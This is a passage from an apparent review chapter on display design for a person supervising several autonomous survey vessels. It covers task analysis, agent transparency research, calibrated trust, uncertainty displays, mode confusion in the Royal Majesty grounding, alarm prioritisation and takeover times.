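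The first six experts corrected a draft table of tasks, arranged by role and by whether the task involved monitoring, detecting, assessing or deciding. Thirteen experts from a commercial drone company then used coloured highlighters to mark on the table how people and automation divided each task at the time and how they should divide it in about 20 years. Eight from a US Air Force training site reviewed the information that people and automation would have to exchange for some of the detection tasks. Cook and Smallman did not ask which displays the experts would like, because in earlier research they had found experts' intuitions about displays to be unreliable.

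Cook and Smallman concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs even for current work and were unlikely to serve future supervisors. The interviews also supported their decision to describe tasks as detecting problems instead of monitoring values. For instance, an operator watches the quality of the pictures from a drone to see whether it is falling below an acceptable level. This suggests that a display should show how far a value is from its limit and which way it is moving. They also expect that operators who now watch oil levels and engine temperatures themselves will leave this to software and will have to check that the software is doing it properly. The display would then need to show whether the monitoring software is working, which an operator who reads the gauges herself does not need to know.

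Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, instead asked experts directly about display elements. They collected 57 kinds of information, such as speed, a map and network connection quality, from more than 60 existing interfaces. Nine people with at least a year's experience of remote operation rated each kind as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at five stages, from self-driving through the operator's intervention and back to self-driving. Five of them rated the information for remote driving and four for remote assistance.

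The ratings for the two jobs were similar, averaging only 0.22 higher for driving. Some of the differences follow from the jobs. During an intervention, the steering angle scored 2.00 for driving and 1.50 for assistance, while maps, routes and trip information mattered more for assistance. Other differences may be due to the small sample. Sound from inside the cabin scored 2.00 for driving and 0.75 for assistance, which Wolf and Diermeyer point out may be because more of the driving group worked in passenger transport.

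The experts on assistance gave explanations of the automation's behaviour a score of only 0.50, too low for inclusion in the prototype display. This seems to conflict with the rules that call for transparency, but the experts were asked only about permanent display. An operator could well want an explanation briefly after an odd manoeuvre without wanting one on the screen permanently.

Wolf and Diermeyer then built a prototype with 29 of the elements, and 36 people tried it online, guiding a vehicle through a series of photographs by clicking on the road. They used the full display first, then a version that showed fewer elements while the vehicle drove itself. They averaged 65 seconds with the second version and 77 with the first, and they rated the second more usable. However, everyone used it second, on the same scene, and a third of the participants noticed no difference between the versions,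 so practice could explain the whole gain.

The participants rated network quality 0.92 and delay 1.00, whereas the experts had rated both 1.50. The participants were working with photographs, which cannot lag. People may not realise that they need to know about delays until delays have caused them trouble, which is a reason to be careful with beginners' lists of the information they want.

None of these ratings measures whether an element helps anyone make a better decision, and tests of whole workstations don't show this either. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a workstation designed around the assistant's main task, handling requests from vehicles. According to Wolf and Diermeyer, it received good usability scores, but the study was not designed to find out which information led to them. To learn that, an experimenter would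 have to remove one item at a time and see whether decisions got worse.

### What distance removes

A person on a ship's bridge learns a lot from sources other than displays. She hears the engine note change, feels the hull slam into a wave and turns her head towards a noise. Interviews can miss these cues because operators hardly notice using them.

Some of them are easy to send ashore, but a supervisor would learn very little from six live engine rooms played through one set of speakers. The experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study rated sound from outside the vehicle at 2.00 for driving and 1.50 for assistance, and three of them suggested a system that forwards only relevant conversations. For the fleet, software could monitor the sound of each thruster and report unusual vibration. It would detect only the kinds of sound it had been trained to detect, so the supervisor should still be able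 to listen for herself. Motion can be handled similarly. A seat that rocked with vessel 4 would make no sense for someone supervising six vessels, but a figure for its roll, shown against the most that the survey gear can tolerate, would give her the information she needs about its motion.

Old data are harder to replace, because a display cannot show data that have not yet arrived. It can show the age of each item and estimate where a vessel is now, but it must draw the estimate differently from a measured position, or the supervisor may mistake one for the other.

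Cameras restore only part of the view because they cover limited angles and make distances hard to judge. In a field test reported in *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people, mainly students, steered a car-sized vehicle round an obstacle course from a control station in the same car park. Each drove with three layouts: camera pictures alone, a view built from lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and a front camera picture combined with a lidar view from above. The drivers finished sooner with the combined layout and rated it more usable than the others, though the time gain only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

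An earlier online study by Boker and Lanir, with 150 participants, found that a view from above could make important features harder to notice. Those participants only watched, while those in the study by Kuczma and colleagues drove, and Kuczma and colleagues suggest that controlling a vehicle makes different demands. If so, the earlier result may be the better guide for a fleet supervisor, who mostly watches. The field test also left out much of the difficulty of driving from a distance. The video link added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay, and nobody measured the total delay. The operators also had to use cameras placed to suit the vehicle's autonomous navigation, only 60 centimetres above the ground.

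A display can also use senses other than sight. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 students and research staff. Each participant monitored a simulated road vehicle and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the one being monitored. Participants had screens alone, the vest alone, or both. The vest vibrated at a point matching each threat's direction, and for the drone it used the chest and abdomen to indicate height. Participants then reported how many threats there were, where they came from and in what order, and rated their own awareness and workload.

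For the drone, self-rated awareness averaged 16.0 with screens alone, 21.5 with the vest alone and 21.5 with both. For the road vehicle, the corresponding averages were 21.3, 23.7 and 25.5. (The 25.5 is from the paper's results table; the text gives 23.7 again.) Workload hardly differed between the three conditions. On the part of the questionnaire about understanding, only the combination scored clearly higher than screens alone.

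Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough to maintain awareness of hazards. The experiment does not establish this, because self-ratings of awareness often disagree with objective measures. The participants' reports of the threats could have provided an objective measure, but the paper gives no results for their accuracy or speed.

The comparison also changes two things at once, the sense used and the information given. The vest used the simulator's own data to vibrate only for actual threats, while people with only the screens had to find the threats in four camera pictures. In the drone task the cameras faced forwards, backwards, up and down, each covering 120 degrees, so a drone approaching directly from the side at the same height would have been outside all four views. A fairer test would mark the threats on the screens as well. The fleet supervisor would have a further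 problem with a vest, because she could not tell from a vibration on her left side which of the six vessels was in trouble.

### Jobs that nobody has done yet

Like MITRE's interviews, goal-directed task analysis depends on people who know the work. Cook and Smallman acknowledge that they were designing for users who did not yet exist, with automation whose abilities they could only estimate. They argue that the core work will remain, since somebody or something will still have to establish whether a vehicle is healthy, whether its path is clear and whether it is collecting useful data. They also expect no improvement in human attention and memory. Current experts can therefore describe the goals of future operators without knowing what tools those operators will use.

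This is convincing for goals that concern a single vehicle, but less so for goals that arise only with several, such as choosing between two vessels that need help at once or returning to one after ten minutes with another. Shi and colleagues leave dispatching and fleet management out of their account of remote operation. The Water Detection System covers part of this gap because its sixth task includes interruptions. The operator notes where she stopped, deals with the other system's alarm, and checks for changes when she comes back. Similarly, a fleet supervisor needs to know what vessel 4 has done since she last looked at it, a requirement that interviews about one vessel would probably never reveal. Designers could find more such requirements by interviewing air traffic controllers and dispatchers, who already divide their attention, or by having people supervise six vessels in a crude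 simulation and noting what information they ask for.

Unforeseen failures are a more serious difficulty, because a list drawn up from foreseen decisions may well lack the clue an operator needs to catch them. Oury and Ritter expect the worst failures of their Mars mission to come from such problems, which only an experienced or lucky operator would catch. In their example, one overheating component heats its neighbours until key parts are destroyed, and the priorities that designers gave the alerts may not reveal the danger until it is too late.

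One approach is ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed around 1990. The display shows the physical relations that hold during normal operation, so an operator can see when one breaks down, even if the designer did not anticipate the fault. For a survey vessel, the display could plot thruster power against speed through the water. A weak thruster, a rope round the propeller or a hull covered in weed would each move the point away from its usual line. The plot would also reveal a fault that the controller had masked by adding power to maintain speed, an effect Bainbridge called camouflage.

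The plot helps only if the vessel measures both quantities and the designer has chosen a relation that the fault disturbs. It also takes up space, and six plots could leave too little room for the short list used to avoid traffic. A reasonable compromise is to keep the plots one step away from the main display and bring one onto it when its point drifts. Designers can test this arrangement with faults chosen by somebody outside the team. If supervisors keep finding a fault only after searching the raw data, the value that revealed it should be on the main display.

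## Showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next

The list for keeping the fleet clear of traffic includes what a vessel plans to do about an approaching ship. No sensor measures that plan, which exists only in the vessel's software. Revealing it is part of transparency, which means showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Raw data do not show why the system is behaving as it is. A drop in speed looks the same whether the control system slowed the vessel or the vessel is losing thrust. An explanation the next morning might help an engineer or an accident investigator, but it would come too late for the supervisor to act on. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, count this kind of traceability among the many meanings researchers give the word "transparency".

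People who build remotely controlled robots use "transparent" in almost the opposite of its usual sense, to describe a system that the operator forgets is there. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls this "seeing-through" transparency, to distinguish it from the "seeing-into" kind that human factors researchers generally mean.

### The agent transparency model

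The best-known way of sorting this information comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what an operator needs to know about the machine itself, which they call an agent.

In the earlier example, the ferry is approaching vessel 4 from the right and will pass about 350 metres away in 12 minutes. Suppose the fleet's minimum distance is 500 metres and no survey gear restricts vessel 4, so it must give way. Its software decides to slow down.

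| Level | Information about the agent | Line on the display for vessel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and actions | Surveying line 12. Slowing from 5 to 4 knots for ferry. |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | Must give way. Ferry at 15 knots would pass 350 m away; minimum 500 m. |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | Will pass 700 m away in 12 min (600–800 m if ferry's speed varies by 1 knot). Not valid if ferry turns. |

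The distances on the third line come from the formula for closest approach. With vessel 4 at 4 knots, **v** becomes (−15, −4) and the ships pass about 716 metres apart. The distance is about 611 metres if the ferry makes 14 knots and about 808 metres if it makes 16.

Unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, these three do not have to build on one another, and Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all of them. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough, so the supervisor could accept this manoeuvre after reading only the first and third lines. If she doubts the vessel, the second line gives her something to check. For example, if the ferry's own radio broadcast gives its speed as 18 knots, she has found an error in the vessel's calculation.

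Chen and colleagues expected the extra information to increase workload because the operator has more to read. They thought software could offset part of the increase by calculating the projections for her.

### What the experiments found

By January 2021, there were enough experiments on transparency for a systematic review. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) selected 17 experimental studies from 1,714 search results. All 17 were in safety-critical fields, and about half were military. Each study compared a display that revealed less about the system with one or more that revealed more. The studies reported their statistics too differently for a proper quantitative comparison, so the review mostly records whether each measure improved, worsened or stayed the same.

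Performance improved most clearly when software made a proposal and the operator had to accept or reject it. In one experiment on uncrewed vehicles, the display first gave only the basic plan, then added the reasoning behind it, and then the projections and uncertainties. Three of the experiments with proposals found that people accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones when they had more information. One found no effect, and none found that accuracy fell.

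Situation awareness either improved or stayed the same in the nine studies that measured it. Several of these used a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. In one, people understood and predicted the robot's behaviour better when the display also showed hazards, constraints and uncertainties. In another, also showing the factors behind the robot's choices brought no gain. In one study, the result depended on the method of measurement, as awareness improved according to SAGAT but not according to the participants' own ratings.

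Contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected, workload increased in only two studies. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, participants rated the work as more physically demanding, which the experimenters attributed to the amount of text participants had to read. The remaining studies found no change or a reduction.

Response times were less consistent. Among the experiments with proposals, extra information made people faster in two, slower in one and made no difference in another. One would expect this if reasons take time to read but sometimes save the operator from working them out.

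In all 17 studies, the fullest display contained everything in the sparser ones. The studies therefore cannot show whether a display of the proposed action and its projected outcome would work just as well without the reasons. Chen and colleagues suggested omitting the reasons in urgent situations, which would save a good deal of screen space.

The benefits also depended on the job. They appeared when people judged proposals or supervised a machine and sometimes took over, but the results were unclear when people only monitored, which is how the example fleet's supervisor spends most of a quiet shift. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) similarly reports that additional information improved performance only when recommendations accompanied it. Perhaps people make little use of reasons until they have a decision to make. If so, the display should give the reasons for vessel 4's manoeuvre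 when the supervisor can still approve or reject it.

Some later experiments found larger and more uniform benefits. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, roughly 190 people worked with automated advice at medium or high transparency. High transparency cut the average time for a correct decision by a quarter and self-rated workload from 57.6 to 53.0. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with the more transparent display used the automation more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload.

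The closest match to the example fleet is the maritime experiment in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to establish what they needed to know, and developed the display with five. Then 34 navigators interpreted what an automatic collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their awareness without increasing their workload. They understood the situation less well in complex traffic, but transparency removed this effect. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. That delay may matter if a supervisor has only forty seconds before the ferry passes, though not if there are twelve minutes.

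Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many experiments, disagree about whether transparency improves performance. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and better situation awareness, according to a later summary by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg. But a doctoral project at the University of Toronto that combined ten experiments did not find conclusive evidence that transparency improves task performance on average.

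Experimenters have tested different things under the name "transparency". Sargent and colleagues identified forms that include the raw data behind a piece of advice, a confidence rating, and instructions about the algorithm before the task begins. Skraaning and colleagues found that even in experiments built on Chen and colleagues' model, designers had assigned the same content to different levels, sometimes within a single display. They judged it premature to call the model validated. The model is still useful for listing what to display, but an average effect for "level 2" means little if level 2 differs from one experiment to the next.

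### Licensed operators and working pilots

Most of the studies in the 2022 review used students or other non-specialists. The main exceptions are three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019).

The first two experiments concerned automation of single components, such as controllers and protective interlocks. The transparent versions showed each component's automatic activity next to it on the ordinary plant displays and had separate displays for monitoring controllers and programs more closely. With these versions, crews responded faster to faults, detected more deviations, completed more of their tasks and found the work less demanding. In the first experiment, the system reported what equipment had failed but not why, and the crews' ratings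 of their own awareness did not improve. In the second, spoken messages that also gave the cause improved those ratings.

In the third experiment, automation carried out a whole plant start-up by itself. Two extra displays listed the step it was executing, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. These displays closely match what the transparency rules call for, but they did not change the crews' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. With the displays, the crews also detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of its information.

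van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. That is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the placement of the information, so it cannot show which mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that the principle extends to agents that take over whole procedures. A seagoing vessel that plans its own route is such an agent. The fleet's designers should therefore put each vessel's plan on the chart that the supervisor already uses to watch traffic, and test whether she still notices the traffic.

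*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues from November 2025, describes an experiment that produced a worse result. Each of 24 qualified Army aviators completed four sessions of a computer exercise with several simultaneous tasks, while software estimated their workload and could take over some of the work. The display showed the automation's state and rationale in only two of the sessions. In one session of each pair, the pilots chose whether to hand over a task, and in the other the software forced the change.

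The transparent display increased the pilots' workload (p = .002) and made them less efficient at handling several tasks. They scored higher on comprehension and projection without it (p = .005), the opposite of what the model would predict. Letting the pilots choose when to hand over also preserved their comprehension, and the opaque display combined with free choice gave the best overall result. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the rationale by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of a mission.

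This result does not establish how useful transparency is in general. The pilots were doing demanding tasks themselves, and they probably learned little about those tasks from the automation's reasons for offering help. A fleet supervisor's main task is to understand the vessels, so information about their plans is directly relevant to her work. But on a busy night she will also be handling several things at once, and the result is a good reason to test the display under that load.

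Almost no evidence of this kind comes from real operations. The main exception is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Skraaning and colleagues examine as a failure of transparency. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if it seemed to be climbing too steeply. The company treated MCAS as a background function that would never need a pilot's attention, and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensors triggered the software, and the crews fought it without being able to see or understand what it was doing.

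The accidents are strong evidence against hiding automation that can fail in a way the crew must handle. It is unclear how much a better display would have helped, because faulty sensor input and lack of training also contributed. The accidents also do not show that all automation should be visible. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars, which works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers do not need to be told how it is braking each wheel. For the fleet, a useful test of whether to display a function is whether the supervisor would ever have to act because it had gone wrong.

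### Whether transparency produces calibrated trust

Designers often justify transparency by its effect on trust. Calibrated trust means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust, since seeing clearly that a machine is unreliable should reduce it. They call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting right advice disuse. They also allow for an operator who correctly rejects the advice but then makes the wrong correction.

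An operator needs more than an accurate overall judgement of the system. Suppose, for example, that vessel 4 proposes 100 manoeuvres, 90 of them right, and that whenever the operator rejects a wrong one, a right one is made instead.

- A supervisor who accepts everything ends up with 90 right manoeuvres.
- One who knows that the vessel is 90% reliable, and therefore rejects ten proposals at random, will on average throw away nine good ones to catch one bad one. She ends up with 82.
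- One who rejects eight of the ten bad proposals and only five of the 90 good ones ends up with 93.

The second supervisor's level of reliance matches the machine's reliability exactly, but she does worst. Supervisors need to tell bad proposals from good ones, so a test should count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. The experiments in the 2022 review that counted them separately give the best evidence for transparency, since both usually improved. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

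The evidence that trust causes this is much weaker. In *Transparent Automated Advice*, people rated their trust at 3.14 on average when the advice was highly reliable and 2.30 when it was less reliable. Transparency did not affect these ratings, and people with the medium-transparency display distinguished good automation from bad about as well as those with the high-transparency one. They had apparently learned how far to trust the automation by using it. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback intended to calibrate people's trust did not make their use of the automation more accurate, but greater transparency did.

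People's trust in automation is also a poor guide to what they do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. Changes in reliability also had more than twice as much effect on trust as on dependence. A questionnaire that shows high trust in the fleet's vessels would therefore reveal little about whether supervisors catch bad manoeuvres.

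Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments concern ships. In the first, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters, 32 of which required a turn. An aid recommended turning left or right and was wrong in four of the 32. In an earlier version, people had followed the aid only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They were particularly reluctant to turn left because doing so went against the collision rules they had learned. In the new version, the aid took those rules into account and participants were told this. They followed it more often and steered more safely.

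Pharmer and colleagues attribute the gain to transparency, but the aid's advice had changed along with the instructions, so it may have become easier to accept because it agreed more often with the rules. A fairer test would give the same advice to two groups and explain its basis to only one.

### Showing uncertainty

A machine that can be wrong should presumably indicate how likely it is to be wrong. Confidence ratings have done poorly in recent tests, though they are the obvious way to do this. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, showing half the participants the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared advice labelled "somewhat" and "highly" confident and also found no gain in accuracy.

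One possible reason is that a rating does not tell people what to check. If vessel 4 reports 80% confidence in its manoeuvre, the supervisor knows that it may be wrong but not where to look. The third line in the example display gives her more information. Even the low end of its range, 600 metres, is safely above the minimum of 500, so a small error in the ferry's speed would not matter. She can also see that a turn by the ferry would invalidate the forecast, so she knows to watch for one.

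This fits the advice of Chen and colleagues, who describe the literature they drew on as far from clear. They suggest ranges instead of numerical probabilities, which people misread at the extremes. A change from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small but raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. They also prefer graphics to numbers for comparing uncertainties. They cite an air traffic experiment by Bass and colleagues in which showing the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than showing the automation's single probability estimate. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

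Chen and colleagues also advise expressing the outcomes of military missions as the chance of success, because people take greater risks when they are thinking about losses. This advice is harder to apply to the fleet, because a "95% chance of passing clear" may reassure a supervisor who would never accept a one in twenty chance of a collision. For safety limits, the display should show the distance remaining before the limit is reached, and designers should compare different wordings in a test.

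The display should treat the age of the data the same way. If vessel 4's position is a minute old, the range on the third line should widen. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and colleagues that used green, yellow and red to mark how reliable each piece of contextual information was, with older information counted as less reliable. Under heavy demands, performance dropped less among people who had these markings than among people who used the aid without them.

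### Clutter, haste and convincing errors

Three lines for each of six vessels make 18 lines, most of which would be routine, and the supervisor would soon stop reading them. Designers can reduce the clutter by drawing some of the information instead of writing it. Chen and colleagues mention a control display for uncrewed vehicles that draws a proposed route as a dashed line on the map and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan. A dashed track for vessel 4 would show its planned route where the supervisor already looks for the ferry.

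Showing detail only on request saves more space, and Vogl and colleagues' results support it for busy operators. But a supervisor who suspects nothing will not ask, and Holder, Huang and colleagues point out in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that intelligent agents are currently worse than people at recognising when someone needs to know something. Fixed triggers would be more dependable than leaving that judgement to the software. The display could open the second line automatically when a vessel changes its plan, when the low end of the projected range falls below the minimum distance, or when two sources give conflicting information about the other ship. If only seconds remain, it should show the action and the outcome first and keep the reasons hidden.

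False reasons are a more serious problem because they can look just like true ones. Suppose vessel 4 is slowing down for the ferry, but its thruster is also failing. The display reads "Slowing from 5 to 4 knots for ferry", the speed drops, and the supervisor takes the drop as confirmation. Without the explanation, she might have wondered why the vessel was slowing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a report by a US expert committee that Endsley chaired, warns that explanations can increase unwarranted trust in the system.

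The display should therefore show evidence that could contradict the reason the system gives. If it shows the commanded speed of 4 knots beside a measured speed of 3.1, the supervisor can see that the vessel is slower than commanded and that the ferry does not account for the difference. This works when the software follows a plan that the display can show directly. It is harder with systems that learn from data, because even their developers may be unable to follow how they work. Engineers then use a second program to produce a simplified account of the decision, and that account may be wrong even when the decision is right. The display should make clear that the reason is an approximation, and designers should not rely on that reason to reveal errors.

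Transparency may also encourage operators to rely on the machine too much. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency significantly increased dependence on automation. Greater dependence helps people who had been ignoring good advice, as the students steering ships had. It could also lead people to accept more bad advice, though the meta-analysis found an overall gain in accuracy across normal operation and automation failures. Most laboratory tasks last less than about an hour and contain several errors, so participants have reason to stay alert. A supervisor who has read six months of correct explanations may no longer check them. Designers could test this by planting a few wrong but plausible explanations in long simulated shifts and counting how many the supervisors catch in time to stop the vessel.

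## Mode changes, alarms and requests to take over

A supervisor who has stopped checking explanations may still respond when the display shows a change of mode, a value outside its limits, or a problem that the system cannot handle alone.

A mode is a state in which the system follows a particular set of rules and responds to inputs in a particular way. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. In the example fleet, the command "hold" might make a surveying vessel stay where it is but make a vessel in transit keep its heading. A supervisor who believes vessel 4 is surveying when it is in transit could send "hold" to keep it in place, and it would continue on its heading instead.

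The FAA chapter on automation recommends having as few modes as possible, because people must remember how each one works and which is active. Rarely used modes are the hardest to remember, so their labels should make their purpose obvious, as "ENG OUT" does for an engine failure function. The chapter also recommends that features common to several modes work the same way in each. In an early version of STARS, a US air traffic control system, the emergency level used different mouse actions and status codes from the full service level, so controllers would have had to use the less familiar interface just when the main one had failed.

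### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Sometimes the system changes mode without a command from the operator. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch thought the ship was about 17 miles from that spot. Nobody was hurt. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) estimated the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

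The ship's autopilot used positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading, speed and elapsed time. The receiver's output included a code for invalid data, but according to the NTSB, the autopilot was not programmed to detect the code or the mode change. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for the wind and sea, which gradually pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

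The receiver sounded an alarm, but only for one second. The NTSB found that dead-reckoned positions replaced GPS positions on the bridge's central console without any perceivable change in the display. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and, according to the NTSB, would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two estimates that both ignored the drift, so they presumably stayed close together.

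The same fault would be dangerous for the example fleet. If vessel 4 lost its GPS signal in a cross-current of half a knot, it would drift about 15 metres a minute and reach a prohibited area 300 metres from its survey line in about 19 minutes, while the chart still showed it on the line. The chart should therefore show the source of each position beside the vessel, and mark any change of source until the supervisor acknowledges it. Software should also check the position against an independent measurement. Where a good chart exists, it could compare the depth the survey vessel already measures with the charted depth at its reported position.

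A clearer display alone might not have prevented the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The NTSB also listed among the contributing factors inadequate international training standards for watchkeepers on ships with electronic navigation.

### Which events deserve an alarm

The Royal Majesty's alarm was too brief, but control room operators more often have too many alarms. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm needs a defined response and that operators need enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. These requirements can help cut the number of alarms. A message that vessel 2 has finished its survey line doesn't meet them if the supervisor has nothing to do about it, so it belongs in a log. An alarm ten seconds before an unavoidable collision doesn't meet them either, because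 no response would help.

An alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequence is and how long the operator has to prevent it. For the example fleet, the priorities might look like this:

| Event | Possible consequence | Time left to act | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel 4 will pass too close to a ferry | Collision | 90 seconds | High |
| Vessel 2 needs nearly full power to keep its speed | Loss of propulsion | 20 minutes | Medium |
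| Vessel 6 will run out of power before it gets home | Vessel adrift | 5 hours | Low |

The time left to act is the time until the harm occurs minus the time the response takes to work. If vessel 4 will reach the ferry in 130 seconds and takes 40 seconds to stop, the supervisor has 90 seconds to act. Priorities also need updating. A low priority is wrong for vessel 6 if nobody has dealt with it after four and a half hours.

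The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) publishes a guide to alarm systems for process plants. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) cites EEMUA's advice that about 5% of alarms should be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. A high-priority label helps operators choose what to deal with first only if most alarms don't have it.

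Plants often fall well short of this. A 2011 briefing by the Energy Institute, a professional body, reports that 35% of alarms are rated high priority, 40% medium and 25% low. In a thesis on one company's alarms, Hills found that high-priority alarms were five to six times as common as the standard allows. One likely reason is that engineers risk blame for an accident if they rate an alarm too low, whereas rating it too high only makes other alarms harder to notice.

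The usual warning example is the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to Heinrich and colleagues, there were 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. They also describe 87% of those alarms as high priority, but that figure is the share of all the alarms configured in the control system, and the share among those that sounded could have been different. If it was the same, about 239 of the 275 were high priority. Under EEMUA's advice, about 14 would have been, few enough for an operator to at least read them.

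That rate equals 250 alarms in ten minutes, compared with EEMUA's recommended peak of 10. However, the Energy Institute reports actual peaks of 220 in oil and gas and 350 in power generation. The operators at Milford Haven may therefore have faced a fairly ordinary number of alarms for a plant in serious trouble.

Fewer alarms would have solved only part of the problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. But it also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, so operators would have had the wrong information even with time to read every alarm. The control panel's graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

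### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

Even with sensible priorities, most alarms may be false. Suppose software checks the traffic around the example fleet once a minute, or 720 times in a 12-hour shift, and two of those checks involve a real hazard. Suppose also that the software detects 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the other checks.

- Real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 per shift
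- False alarms: 718 × 0.05 = 35.9 per shift
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 / 37.8, or about 5%.

About 19 out of 20 alarms from a 95% accurate detector are therefore false. Detecting every hazard would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 5.3%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave 3.6 false alarms per shift and raise that share to about 35%. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 3,400 harmless checks.

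The supervisor would get an alarm about every 19 minutes, which is below EEMUA's recommended maximum average of one every ten minutes, so counting alarms would not reveal this problem.

According to the FAA chapter, people tend to ignore, distrust or turn off an alarm that is unlikely to be true, an effect known as "cry wolf". This is understandable, since a supervisor who dismissed every traffic alarm would be right 95% of the time, but she would miss both hazards. If she investigated each false alarm for two minutes, it would take 72 minutes of her shift. The FAA recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the event is rare. This may make them more patient, but it does not help them recognise the real alarms. Showing the other ship's closest approach with each alarm would help, because the supervisor could then check the alarm in a few seconds.

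The FAA chapter does not give a false-alarm rate at which people stop responding, and designers cannot choose a good setting without knowing how their own operators respond. If cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% also lowered the detection rate from 95% to 80%, the software would miss a hazard every two and a half shifts on average, instead of one every ten. But the supervisor might act in time on 60% of real alarms when nearly all alarms are false, and on 95% when about a third are real. She would then deal with 1.14 hazards per shift at the original setting and 1.52 at the less sensitive one. The less sensitive setting would be safer in this case, though different response rates could reverse the result.

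Designers could also have the software repeat each check before raising an alarm. If errors on successive checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25% and the detection rate to about 90%, so roughly half the alarms would be real. The second check would delay alarms by up to a minute. However, errors often have a lasting cause, so software that misclassifies a buoy as a boat will probably do so again a minute later.

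### How long a takeover takes

Some alarms are takeover requests, which tell the operator to assume control or make a decision, usually by a deadline. The operator has to get through four steps:

1. notice the request and which vessel it concerns
2. understand what the vessel was doing and what has gone wrong
3. decide what to do
4. find the right control and send the command.

The vessel then takes time to respond, so the designer has to work backward from the moment of danger, as when setting the time limit for noticing a mode change.

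Published response times vary widely, partly because they cover different steps. According to the FAA chapter, a person who monitors only one critical function can respond to a malfunction within a second, while someone busy with another task takes several seconds. These figures probably cover little more than noticing the fault and making a practised response. Saghafian and colleagues cite 27 seconds for recovering from a secondary task, while Wolf and Diermeyer's averages of 65 and 77 seconds cover guiding a vehicle through a whole scene.

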